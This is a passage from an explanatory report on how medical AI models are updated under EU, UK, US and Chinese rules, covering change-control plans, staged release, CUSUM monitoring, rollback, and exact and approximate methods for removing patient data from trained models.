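Under the EU's AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must repeat its conformity assessment, the check that the product meets the law, after a "substantial modification". Changes that the maker specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as one, and the Act explicitly applies this to systems that keep learning in use. This exemption resembles a PCCP, but medical devices also fall under separate EU device law, which has its own test for changes that need approval, so a change exempt under the AI Act may still need review. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the device rules that would let a maker agree a change control plan with the body that certifies its device.

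UK device law does not yet provide for PCCPs. The MHRA supports them and follows international principles, but its guidance is still high-level and nobody has put it into practice. Under the current rules, even a limited change may trigger a reassessment.

In China, a retrained model needs a new review if its performance differs significantly from the registered version's, even if it performs better. Under a typical US change-control plan, the maker would have to return to the regulator only if the model failed a test.

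### One update, from trigger to release

Suppose the ward score now runs in 20 hospitals, and monitoring shows that patients deteriorate 30% more often than it predicts. The maker first checks the data supply, because a missing laboratory code can look like drift but needs a repair rather than a new model. Delegates at an MHRA workshop suggested that monitoring results could trigger a planned update once they crossed a preset limit, but noted that change-control plans are not generally meant for responding to device failures. Gradual drift fits a retraining plan, but if the score has already contributed to deaths, the maker should withdraw or correct it at once instead of waiting for the next scheduled version.

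Before retraining, the maker freezes a copy of the training data and records the dates, the exclusions and the definition of the outcome. It stores these with the training code, the resulting parameters, the alert threshold and the software that translates hospital codes into inputs. Each score in a patient's record should carry the version number so that an investigator looking into a missed case can tell which model produced the score.

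After the tests on stored cases, the new version runs alongside the old one. It calculates scores from live data, but staff see only the old version's alerts. The FDA calls this shadow deployment. It can reveal problems with live data, like those that may have lowered eCART's live performance. It can also reveal that a threshold no longer suits the model, as with the tuberculosis program.

If treatment works, silent running is biased towards the new version. When only the old version flags a patient, staff treat the patient, who may recover, and the alert then looks false. When only the new version flags a patient, nobody acts on the hidden alert, and it looks correct if the patient deteriorates. A better silent score therefore doesn't prove that the new version is better. Silent running also can't show whether nurses will respond to the new alerts or start to ignore them.

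The next stage is a limited release, for example to two of the 20 hospitals. Each ward or hospital should switch as a whole so that its staff don't have to work with two versions at once. If the maker draws lots to decide which hospitals go first, it can compare the two versions over the same weeks and separate the effect of the update from that of a winter flu wave. This comparison is easier to defend than one that uses a hold-out group, because every patient still gets a score.

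A small release can miss rare harm, just as a small test can. Before the release starts, the maker needs to decide how many patients each stage requires, which results will stop the release and who has the authority to stop it. Whoever has that authority needs to be able to act without waiting for a scheduled committee meeting, because patients could be harmed in the meantime.

### A control chart for small, steady losses

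A maker that looks at each week separately may miss a modest rise in errors, because no single week looks alarming. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the excess:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of errors in week t, and k is an allowance that the chart subtracts each week. C starts at 0, and the maker stops the release when C reaches a limit h. Because C cannot fall below 0, a run of good weeks before the update cannot offset bad weeks after it.

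Suppose clinicians check 200 randomly chosen cases a week. The old version made about four serious errors per 200, and the maker considers eight unacceptable. A natural allowance lies about halfway between, so k = 6. (The best value in theory is 4/ln 2, or about 5.8.) With h = 7, a run might look like this:

| Week | Serious errors | C before | Change (errors − 6) | C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
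| 1 | 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | +1 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 9 | 4 | +3 | 7, stop |

If errors occur independently and the true average stays at four a week, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 800 weeks. If the average doubles to eight, the chart signals after about four weeks on average. A rule that stops the release only when a single week has at least 12 errors would give false alarms about as rarely, once in 1,100 weeks, but take about nine weeks on average to detect the doubling.

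More charts produce more false alarms. A maker that keeps a chart for each of ten hospitals should expect a false alarm about every 80 weeks, and more often if it also keeps charts for patient groups. The method also needs outcomes that are known soon after the prediction. Staff know within a day whether a ward patient deteriorated, but a score that predicts emergency admission over the next year would not have its first complete result until a year after release.

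### Going back to an earlier version

To roll back, the maker has to restore everything the old version used, including its threshold, prompts and code translations. Restoring only the parameters could pair an old model with a new threshold. A maker that builds on another company's foundation model may have no old version to restore if the supplier has withdrawn it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) advises makers to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version and to receive notice of changes.

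The delegates at the MHRA workshop thought a plan should state when the maker will roll back, how it numbers and retires versions, and how it will tell users. They distinguished returning to the previous model from switching to a different AI version or to no AI. If a safety problem prompts the rollback, the maker should report it to its monitoring system for devices already on the market.

Rolling back is a poor remedy if the maker retrained the model because the old version had become inaccurate. *AEGIS* (2026), a proposed system for governing updates, allows for this case. Its software takes in new data, retrains the model, monitors performance and issues one of four decisions on each candidate: approve, approve with conditions, send to clinical review or reject. A separate alarm flags problems with the version already in use. The developers applied the same design, with different settings,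 to predicting sepsis and to outlining brain tumours on scans. In simulated updates to the sepsis model, the system issued all four decisions. It also reached the worst case, in which the released model had triggered the alarm and no acceptable replacement existed.

A conventional test of each candidate would have reported only the rejection, and a hospital might have assumed that keeping the old version was safe. But the AEGIS results come from simulations, so they show that software can apply written rules consistently, not that the limits in those rules are right or that a hospital would act on an alarm in time.

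If no version were acceptable, the hospital would have to work without AI. Delegates at the workshop doubted that this would always be practical. Services come to depend on electronic systems, and staffing and working habits change around them. A clinic that has cut its triage staff, for example, cannot bring them back at short notice. Delegates thought major outages belonged in business continuity plans rather than in a PCCP, but they found it unclear whether the maker or the hospital has to keep the service running. A hospital could test its fallback by switching the AI off for a shift, though no delegate is recorded as proposing this.

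### What delegates at the UK workshop wanted from plans

The MHRA workshop's delegates, whose views are not the agency's policy, considered two products besides NHS Safe Summarisation. DeepX AI's Dermosight helps pharmacies decide which skin lesions might be cancer. Eye2Gene, still a research tool, uses retinal scans and genetic data to help identify inherited eye diseases.

The delegates agreed strongly that regulators need to consider cumulative change. Several updates, each too small for a review, can together alter a product's risks, and nobody could say when the product effectively becomes a new device. The delegates wanted change-control plans to record successive updates against fixed performance measures and to state how much total change triggers a reassessment. Comparing each version with the original would catch a slow loss of accuracy, but not changes in how people use the tool.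 For example, a maker might reword an output from "consider a biopsy" to "biopsy advised" and later move it to the top of the screen. Doctors might rely less on their own judgement after each step, while the model's accuracy stayed the same.

Human review can also weaken without any update. Delegates suggested managing a change in the quality of review as a type of product change, and held makers responsible for designing products that support real review. This matters because a change-control plan's impact assessment may assume that a clinician will catch the model's mistakes. If clinicians caught 80% of serious errors when the product was new but catch 50% two years later, 2.5 times as many reach patients, even if the model makes the same number of errors.

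For rare diseases, a maker may never collect enough cases to monitor an update properly. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, it needs about 200 confirmed cases under each version. A clinic that confirms 20 cases a year would need ten years to collect 200, and genetic results can take a long time to arrive. Pooling cases across clinics would help, but for some conditions even the national total will be small. The delegates wanted standards of evidence that are realistic for such diseases. They also argued that a PCCP should not include changes the maker cannot adequately monitor, and for some rare diseases these two aims may conflict.

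A benchmark, the fixed set of cases used to test each version, can also go out of date. If Eye2Gene adds genes, patient groups or new cameras, the original cases will become less representative of its work. Yet replacing them changes the standard that the regulator accepted. Developers can address this by testing both the old and new versions of the model on both sets of cases at the changeover. If the two versions perform equally well on each set, but both score lower on the new one, the drop is due to harder cases rather than a worse model.

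Dermosight raised the question of whether a plan could include a fix for unequal performance. UK datasets contain few images of darker skin, and DeepX wanted advance agreement on how it could retrain the model once better data became available. Delegates supported this in principle if performance stayed within preset limits and the intended purpose did not change. They were more cautious about using artificial images, which can amplify bias. They also preferred to address the problem in the design, before release, because patients with darker skin would otherwise bear the risk while the maker collected evidence.

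### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The PCCP suits changes that the maker can describe and test in advance, which is harder to do for a product built on a language model. On 18 August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper about such products, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to the FDA's web page for the paper, it is not guidance, changes no policy and does not address whether its ideas fit the agency's current legal powers.

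The agency is considering a risk grid. One axis runs from giving information to acting without supervision, and the other measures the harm from relying on a wrong output. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low and advice on adjusting basal insulin ranks high, even though both are only text. Makers would test the finished product on a set of skills, much as medical schools test students, and then confirm the results with real or realistic cases, using methods that range from past records and shadow deployment to a prospective study.

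Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's account, explains how this would apply to updates. After a change to the model, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the safety filters, the maker would repeat the tests done before release and compare the new results with the original ones. The FDA acknowledges that makers may find it difficult to specify such changes fully in a PCCP. It is considering controls ranging from a note in the maker's own quality records to authorisation before each change, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

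Some changes come from the foundation model's supplier, and the maker may not know about them. In 2024 Innolitics proposed to the FDA that makers repeat a fixed test every night to catch such changes. The test can detect a large change quickly if the maker allows for ordinary variation between runs. It cannot detect drift in the patient population, because its cases never change.

The FDA also wants to know how useful voluntary files on foundation models would be. A supplier would confidentially give the agency details such as where the training data came from, known failures, results for different patient groups and its commitments to announce updates. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application without seeing the secrets in it. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the maker would still have to prove its product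 is safe.

The weakness is that suppliers don't have to take part. Innolitics quotes the FDA's phrase "limited incentive to disclose". A supplier with many medical customers might file to attract more of them, but one for which medicine is a small market has little reason to. Even a complete file describes the model only at one point in time. A supplier's binding promise to give notice of changes and keep the old version available would probably do more to make updates predictable for a maker than a description of the model's architecture.

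### More monitoring in exchange for less certainty

The most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before release if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests, independent clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs, and checks for drift. The agency also raises the possibility of using AI supervisors for some of this work, though they would need testing too.

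Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to makers of such devices, strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before release tests one version in one population and can bankrupt a small company. It also rightly points out that such a study misses failures that appear only in use.

But monitoring detects a fault only after it has affected patients. Suppose hospitals use a product 10,000 times a week and an update doubles its rate of serious errors from 2% to 4%. That adds 200 errors a week. The control chart above, based on 200 checked cases a week, would take about four weeks to signal, so patients would face about 800 extra errors. A test of about 1,140 cases per version before release would have an 80% chance of detecting the same increase without putting anyone at risk. Relying on monitoring instead of testing before release makes more sense for the rash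 cream than for insulin, because a patient can recover from a bad recommendation about the cream while the maker is still collecting data.

A maker can also reduce the uncertainty by limiting what the language model controls. Innolitics cites the example of UpDoc, a clinician-supervised product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Its language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the result. An update to the model could not change that protocol, though it could still cause the model to misinterpret a patient.

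Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed a similar exchange, in which data from after release could fill some gaps, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept it. She adds that the quality rules require new checks when a maker changes a design, whereas a generative product's performance can drift without any distinct change. New monitoring duties may therefore need new legal powers. More basically, she notes that the FDA does not discuss how makers should define the requirements from which they derive their pass marks.

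### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the risk grid in principle but objects to sharp boundaries, because if a small difference in wording moves a product into a much stricter category, companies will design around the boundary instead of the risk. The Chamber also rejects the term "competency" because it suggests human-like general ability, and wants tests of the specific tasks a device performs. It asks for examples of when silent running would be sufficient evidence.

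Provider groups want technology companies held responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is true of the model itself, but hospitals hold the records of what happened to patients. A maker cannot keep the control chart above unless hospitals send it confirmed errors, so a rule that puts the whole duty on makers would also have to give them access to outcomes.

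The disagreement predates the discussion paper. In a consultation that closed in December 2025 on monitoring AI devices, patients asked for stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies preferred to rely on existing rules, according to MedTech Dive. The hospital association proposed that a detailed monitoring plan could help streamline clearance, 24x7 reported, and the FDA later put forward a similar exchange.

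The comment period for the discussion paper closed on 19 October 2026. Two weeks later, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) covered the responses, and the agency was still planning to develop a policy. Covington expects that a formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, more than five years before its final guidance on PCCPs. In the meantime, makers learned the agency's expectations from the individual plans it approved.

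### Is learning from patients a form of research?

All these rules treat a learning model as a product. Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024), in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine Be Classified as Research?*, argue that there is a strong initial case for also treating its use as medical research. A model that keeps learning in use draws on the care of today's patients to improve its performance for later ones. If that is research, the patients are research subjects, and normally an ethics committee would have to review the system and the patients would have to consent.

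Doctors also learn from their patients without asking for consent, but their experience is a by-product of care, whereas a company designs a learning system to collect data and change its behaviour in many hospitals. A stronger argument against requiring consent is that the system resembles quality improvement, in which hospitals constantly measure their results and adjust their practice without calling it research. US rules for federally supported research define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A model that tunes itself to one hospital arguably produces only local knowledge, while one that pools lessons from 50 hospitals looks more like research. Under that distinction, the lightest ethical oversight would fall on locally adapted copies, which are the hardest for regulators to monitor.

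Faden, Kass and colleagues had already argued in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (2013) that the line between research and treatment is a poor guide to how much protection patients need, and that patients have some duty to contribute to learning that improves care. On this approach, oversight would depend on the added risk and burden. A model that adjusts the order of a waiting list by a few places might need only a public notice, while one that tries out different drug doses would need much more.

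Consent would also be hard to arrange. A patient could refuse to let the model learn from their record but would still receive a score shaped by other patients' records. If many people refused, the model would learn from an unrepresentative group. The case for consent is weakest for a device like the iLet, which learns from its user's glucose readings to treat that user.

Locked releases avoid part of the problem because the model does not change while it is guiding a patient's care. The maker retrains it later on stored records, which hospitals already use for many purposes. But staged release can bring the problem back. If a maker randomly chooses which hospitals get a new version first and then compares patients' outcomes across hospitals, it has set up something very close to a randomised trial, even if the FDA approved every step in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

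## Removing patient data exactly

A patient who lets a model learn from their record can change their mind after training has finished. Retraining the model from scratch without that record removes its influence exactly, but this can take a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to get the same result with less.

### Who asks for removal

In one health case, the deletion request came from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on 500,000 British volunteers. *A.I.'s un-learning problem* (Pastis, 2023) reports that James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, had already trained a model on the data when UK Biobank emailed him that some participants had withdrawn. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart et al., 2019), which Zou co-wrote, reproduces the email and presents a fast way to delete records from models that sort data into clusters. The method does not work for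 deep neural networks.

UK Biobank's rules are still stricter about data than about models. Under the procedure in *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, which applies from 1 April 2026, researchers lose access to files containing a withdrawn participant's data until they complete an update, which takes a day or two. The procedure has no step for models they have already trained. Under UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, researchers must return a model's parameters so that others can use them. They may also share the trained model, unless it could reproduce or generate individual participants' data. Models trained on a participant's data can therefore reach many laboratories before the participant withdraws. Our Future Health's *How can I leave the programme?* describes a similar limit. The study destroys the data and samples of people who withdraw fully,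 apart from data it must keep for purposes such as auditing, but cannot remove them from past research.

Data may also need to be removed because of an error. If a laboratory swaps two patients' samples, the maker needs to correct both records and compare the updated model with one trained on the corrected data.

When a data-sharing agreement ends, a whole project's records may have to be deleted. UK Biobank plans to have researchers confirm that they have deleted downloaded data from completed or terminated projects, and to audit the results.

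People may also dispute whether a model's maker had permission to use the data. In 2025 NHS England paused Foresight, a model that predicts health outcomes, over concerns about its use of family doctors' records (Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*). The campaign group medConfidential argues in *The Adolescent Health Study* that the project trained on data from 55 million patients that was shared only for Covid purposes. NHS England points out that the trained model never leaves a secure environment, which limits who could extract information from it but doesn't remove any patient's data. NHS England could still remove the disputed records by training the model again without them, but this would be expensive. ZME Science therefore overstated the problem when it reported that nobody can remove a person's record once such a model is trained.

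### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent on which the processing relied or when the processing was unlawful. The right has exceptions, including one for scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. The regulation does not mention trained models, so whether the right applies to a model depends largely on whether the model itself contains personal data.

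The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the maker never meant the model to reveal it. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone, using means reasonably likely to be used, could extract the personal data of people in the training set from the model or obtain it through queries. Regulators judge this case by case and should not accept a maker's claim of anonymity without evidence.

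The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model, although it still applies to the stored training records. If the model is not anonymous and the maker processed the data unlawfully, patients can request deletion and regulators can order it. The order may cover the unlawfully processed part of the dataset or, if erasing only that part is not possible, the whole dataset, the model or both. It has to be proportionate, and the regulator can consider whether retraining would solve the problem, what it would cost and how much data is involved. A maker that can retrain cheaply therefore has a better chance of keeping its product.

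The opinion also affects hospitals that buy models. They should check whether the developer used data unlawfully, for example whether a court or regulator has already found an infringement. The developer may also have to tell them about an erasure. But the EDPB did not analyse the GDPR's special rules for health data or set a technical standard for removing a record from a model.

### What US regulators have ordered

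The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered companies to delete entire models. In March 2022 it announced a settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the companies had collected children's data without properly notifying parents and getting their consent. The settlement required the companies to destroy any "affected work product", and to destroy the data as well unless parents agreed to let them keep it.

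According to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), the work product included any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data. The companies had 90 days to destroy it and had to confirm this in a sworn statement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* describes this as the first such penalty under the US children's online privacy law.

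The FTC had imposed similar orders in cases involving the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and the photo app Everalbum, according to *FTC Sanctions WW International for exploiting children's personal data*. The Quint's *Death to Algorithms* reports that Everalbum had to delete the data of users who had not given express consent, along with any facial recognition models built with users' photos.

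Read literally, "in whole or in part" covers a model trained on a million records even if only one came from a child using Kurbo. Editing that model afterwards would not obviously help, since the company would still have developed it partly with the child's data. A new model trained from scratch without that data would fall outside the definition.

### What counts as exact

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define exact removal by comparing two procedures. If D is the full training set and x the record to remove, then:

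distribution of models after training on D and unlearning x = distribution of models after training on D without x

The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. A neural network usually starts from random parameters and sees its examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Training on different data can also produce the same model, so an auditor can't establish exact removal by inspecting the parameters. Bourtoule and colleagues rely on the training procedure as evidence, so in practice a maker has to keep its code and logs.

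Full retraining without the patient's record is the reference method for exact removal. The maker has to repeat every step that used the record, including the choice of inputs, the calibration and the alert threshold if the patient's data helped to set them. This is practical for many hospital models. The admission model at Perth Children's Hospital, for example, took about five minutes to retrain. Retraining is much less practical for a large language model. Pastis cites a reported cost of more than $100 million for training GPT-4.

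Continuing to train the old model on other patients does not exactly remove a deleted record's influence. Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so later parameters still depend indirectly on that record.

Even exact removal leaves behind what the model learned about a person from other people's records. If a woman withdraws her genome but her daughter does not, the daughter's record still contains half of the mother's DNA. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) warns that family patterns can persist in a model after one person's data is removed. A model trained without the mother's record would also contain the daughter's patterns, so it meets the definition of exact removal but still reveals something about the mother.

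### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA, limits how much of the model each patient can affect. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. With 100,000 patients, it could work as follows:

1. The maker divides the patients at random into 10 shards of 10,000. Each patient belongs to only one shard, so all of a patient's admissions must stay together.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The ten models exchange no parameters or gradients.
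3. It divides each shard into, say, 10 slices of 1,000 patients. It trains the shard's model on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and saves the parameters after each step.
4. For a new patient, the ten models vote on a diagnosis or the software averages their predictions.

If a patient in the seventh slice of shard 3 withdraws, the maker deletes the record and every saved state from the seventh step onwards. It then restarts from the state saved after the sixth step and repeats the last four steps without that patient's record. The other nine models were not trained on the record, so they don't change. The removal is exact because the same procedure could have produced the same models if the record had never been included.

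Sharding alone cuts the retraining from 100,000 patients to about 10,000. Slicing adds a smaller saving. If every step makes the same number of passes through its data, training a shard takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of computation. Removing a patient in the last slice means repeating only the last step, which takes 10 units, but removing one in the first slice means repeating every step, which takes all 55. The average is 38.5 units, or 70% of the full amount, and it stays above two-thirds however many slices there are.

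Sharding works with any kind of model, but slicing requires one that can continue training from a saved state, such as a neural network or logistic regression. The training algorithm chooses each question in a decision tree to fit all the available data, so the maker would have to rebuild the tree when a slice is added. The maker of a tree-based score like eCART could therefore use shards but would gain nothing from slices.

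### When many patients withdraw

Deletions soon reach most of the shards. With S shards and k patients chosen at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is:

S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^k]

| Patients removed together | Shards affected, on average | Patients in those shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 41,000 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 65,000 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 88,000 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 96,000 |

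If the maker handles 20 deletions one at a time, it retrains on about 200,000 patients in total, compared with 2 million for retraining the whole model each time. If it handles them together, it retrains on about 88,000, compared with 100,000 for one full retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also lists simultaneous requests in several shards as a weakness of the method.

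A maker can retrain fewer models if it knows which records are likely to be withdrawn together. Suppose one hospital supplied the records of 10,000 of the patients under an agreement that may end. If the maker spreads those records across the shards at random, it will have to retrain all ten models when the agreement ends. If it gives the hospital its own shard, it can delete one model and keep the other nine. But the hospital's model then learns only from that hospital's patients, who may differ from everyone else. Grouping individual patients by how likely they are to withdraw carries a similar risk, because willingness to share data may vary with age or ethnicity.

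### What sharding costs in accuracy

Each model in the ensemble learns from fewer examples, and voting recovers only some of the lost accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards with 50 slices each. The method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases.

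ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was much harder. The method was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the share of images whose correct category was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a network already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points. This approach suits medical imaging, but the removal is exact only if the withdrawn patient's scans were not in the earlier training data.

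None of these tests was medical, and accuracy is likely to fall most for rare diseases. If 50 of the 100,000 patients have a particular disease, each shard has about five of them. Chance makes the split uneven, so typically about one shard in ten has two or fewer. If four of the ten models learn to recognise the disease and the other six mistake it for something common, a majority vote will miss it, even though a single model trained on all 50 cases might have found it. Putting all 50 in one shard would not help, because the other nine models would outvote that one.

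Bourtoule and colleagues mention that a record could belong to more than one shard, although this slows deletion. A maker could do this for the rare disease alone, putting its 50 patients in every shard. If one of them withdrew, the maker would have to retrain all ten models, but only one withdrawal in 2,000 would come from this group, so the average work per deletion would hardly change. This protects only rare conditions that the maker has identified. Patients with an unlabelled combination of two common diseases would still be thinly spread across the shards.

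### Certified removal

For some simple models, the maker can correct the parameters directly and prove that the result is close to retraining. Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call this certified removal. It is weaker than exact unlearning because it allows a small, stated difference. For every set T of possible models:

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

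The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, removal is exact. Suppose instead that ε is 0.1, δ is negligible, and half of all retrained models would give a certain result, such as a risk above 30% for a particular patient. After certified removal, the probability of that result is between 45% and 55%.

The correction uses one step of Newton's method, a standard way of finding the lowest point of a curve. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the remaining records and H its curvature, both measured at the old parameters:

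new parameters = old parameters − H⁻¹ × g

Suppose a model has one parameter, the length of stay it predicts for everyone, and minimises half the squared error. Four patients stayed 1, 2, 3 and 10 days, so the parameter is the average stay, 4. The patient who stayed 10 days then withdraws. For the other three, the gradient at 4 is (4 − 1) + (4 − 2) + (4 − 3) = 6, and the curvature is 3. The new parameter is 4 − 6/3 = 2, which is exactly the average of 1, 2 and 3.

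One step is exact here because the curvature is the same everywhere. In logistic regression, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so one step leaves a small error whose direction could reveal something about the deleted record. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term to the loss when they first train the model. It shifts the parameters a little in a random direction, which hides the remaining error. A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. The errors from successive deletions add up, so the maker has to retrain fully once the total exceeds what the noise can hide.

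### Why the proof stops at simple models

The proof requires a loss with a single lowest point, so that retraining always leads to the same parameters. Linear and logistic regression with a standard penalty on large parameters have this property. A deep network's loss has many low points, and retraining without one patient could end up at a different one, far from where a single step would lead. The size of H is another obstacle for deep networks, because H has one row and one column for each parameter. A regression with 100 inputs needs 10,000 numbers, while a network with a million parameters needs a trillion, or about four terabytes.

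A maker can still use the method on the last layer of a deep network. It trains the other layers on public images, freezes them, and fits the last layer as a simple regression on its own patients' data. The certificate then covers only what the last layer learned.

One step may not be enough even for a simple model if it has very many inputs. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) disputes Guo and colleagues' conclusion for such models. This matters for genetics, where a study may measure more variants than it has patients. The paper also notes that many removal methods for deep networks have shown promising results but lack such guarantees.

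### How this differs from differential privacy

The formula for certified removal comes from differential privacy, a way of training in which added noise limits how much any one patient can affect the model. Differential privacy applies this limit to every patient from the start, whereas certified removal lets the model learn freely from a patient until that patient withdraws.

A maker that has trained with differential privacy at ε = 0.1 could therefore leave the model unchanged after one withdrawal and still meet the certified standard at the same ε. But the guarantee weakens as more people withdraw. After 50 withdrawals, the effective ε is 50 × 0.1 = 5, so a result could be up to e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as after retraining.

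Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a form of unlearning because some influence from each patient's data always remains. Setting ε to zero would remove that influence, but it would also stop the model from learning anything from anyone's data. Their objection is sound if the aim is exact removal. The EDPB's test for anonymity depends instead on how likely someone is to obtain personal data from the model. A model with strong differential privacy might pass that test without unlearning anything, though its maker would still have to delete the patient's stored record when the law required it.

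### Building a system so that removal is cheap

To remove a patient's data, the maker must first know where it went. For each model version, the maker needs a list of the records that trained it, the shard or slice each record belonged to, and any other models built from that version. The list is sensitive, so the maker can store coded identifiers and keep the key elsewhere. Without the list, a maker that receives a valid removal request may have to retrain everything, including models the patient's data never influenced.

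For many hospital models, the simplest approach is to collect deletion requests and handle them together at the next scheduled retraining. With monthly retraining, a patient waits about 15 days on average, and the maker needs to test only one new version however many people withdraw. The maker can stop using the record immediately, but the old model still reflects the patient's data until the replacement is ready. The GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to respond to a request, so a yearly schedule would be much harder to defend. In the US, a change-control plan could list retraining after deletions as a planned modification, with the same tests as any other new version.

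A rolling window removes old patient records without anyone requesting it. If a maker always trains from scratch on the latest two years of data, every record eventually drops out. This does not work if each version starts from the previous version's parameters.

A system can also keep patient data out of its parameters by holding past cases in a searchable store and comparing each new patient with the most similar ones. Guo and colleagues call removal from such nearest-neighbour models trivial, because the maker just deletes the entry. This works only if the network that measures similarity learned from other data, and the maker also has to clear the entry from backups and search indexes.

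Removable adapters suit larger groups. If each hospital has its own adapter on a shared frozen model, the maker can delete that adapter when the hospital's agreement ends. Xayn, a German company that recommends online content, trained a small separate model for each user, according to Pastis. Separate models work for personal preferences and for an insulin pump that adapts to its wearer, but they would defeat the purpose of a sepsis score, which is useful because it applies what it learned from some patients to others.

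All these designs can fail if a maker forgets its old copies. A maker that keeps version 4 so that hospitals can roll back from version 5 also keeps whatever version 4 learned from patients who have since withdrawn. The same is true of replay stores and copies on hospital servers. The maker can retrain version 4 without those patients, but then hospitals would roll back to a model that no one has used in practice. If it deletes version 4 instead, it needs another fallback ready in case version 5 goes wrong.

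## Removing patient data approximately, and what else is lost

If retraining would take too much time or computing power, a maker can edit the finished model instead. Approximate unlearning trains the model a little further to bring it close to the one that retraining without the patient's record would have produced. This often takes minutes instead of hours, and it works on deep networks, where certified removal does not. But there is no proof that the record's influence is gone, and the edit can damage what the model learned from other patients.

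### Raising the loss on the forget set

The gentlest edit is to keep training the old model on the retain set so that it gradually forgets the rest, but it may not forget enough. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to remove the influence of a random tenth of the training images from a model that classifies everyday photographs. A model retrained without those images misclassified 5.2% of them. The original model, after further training on only the remaining images, misclassified 0.6%, so it still fitted the removed images too well.

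Gradient ascent pushes harder. It runs ordinary training in reverse, moving every parameter in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the process has no natural end. Makers therefore hold the loss on the retain set down at the same time. Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026), in *REMEDI*, give one such objective:

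total loss = (1 − λ) × loss on retain set − λ × loss on forget set

A larger λ puts more weight on forgetting. Take again the one-parameter model that predicts the same length of stay for everyone. Ninety retained patients stayed 2 days on average, and ten patients who have since withdrawn stayed 3 days. The original model predicts 2.1 days, and retraining would give exactly 2. The combined loss is lowest at:

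prediction = (2 − 5λ) / (1 − 2λ)

With λ = 0.1 the prediction is 1.88 days, and with λ = 0.4 it is 0 days. From λ = 0.5 upwards the objective has no minimum, so training would lower the prediction indefinitely. Every positive λ overshoots the retrained model's prediction, because the objective rewards errors on the withdrawn patients when the aim was to ignore them.

In a larger model, the overshoot hits patients who resemble the forgotten ones. The gradient test for catastrophic forgetting applies here too, with the sign reversed. If f is a forgotten patient's gradient, r a retained patient's and η the step size:

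change in retained patient's loss ≈ η × (f · r)

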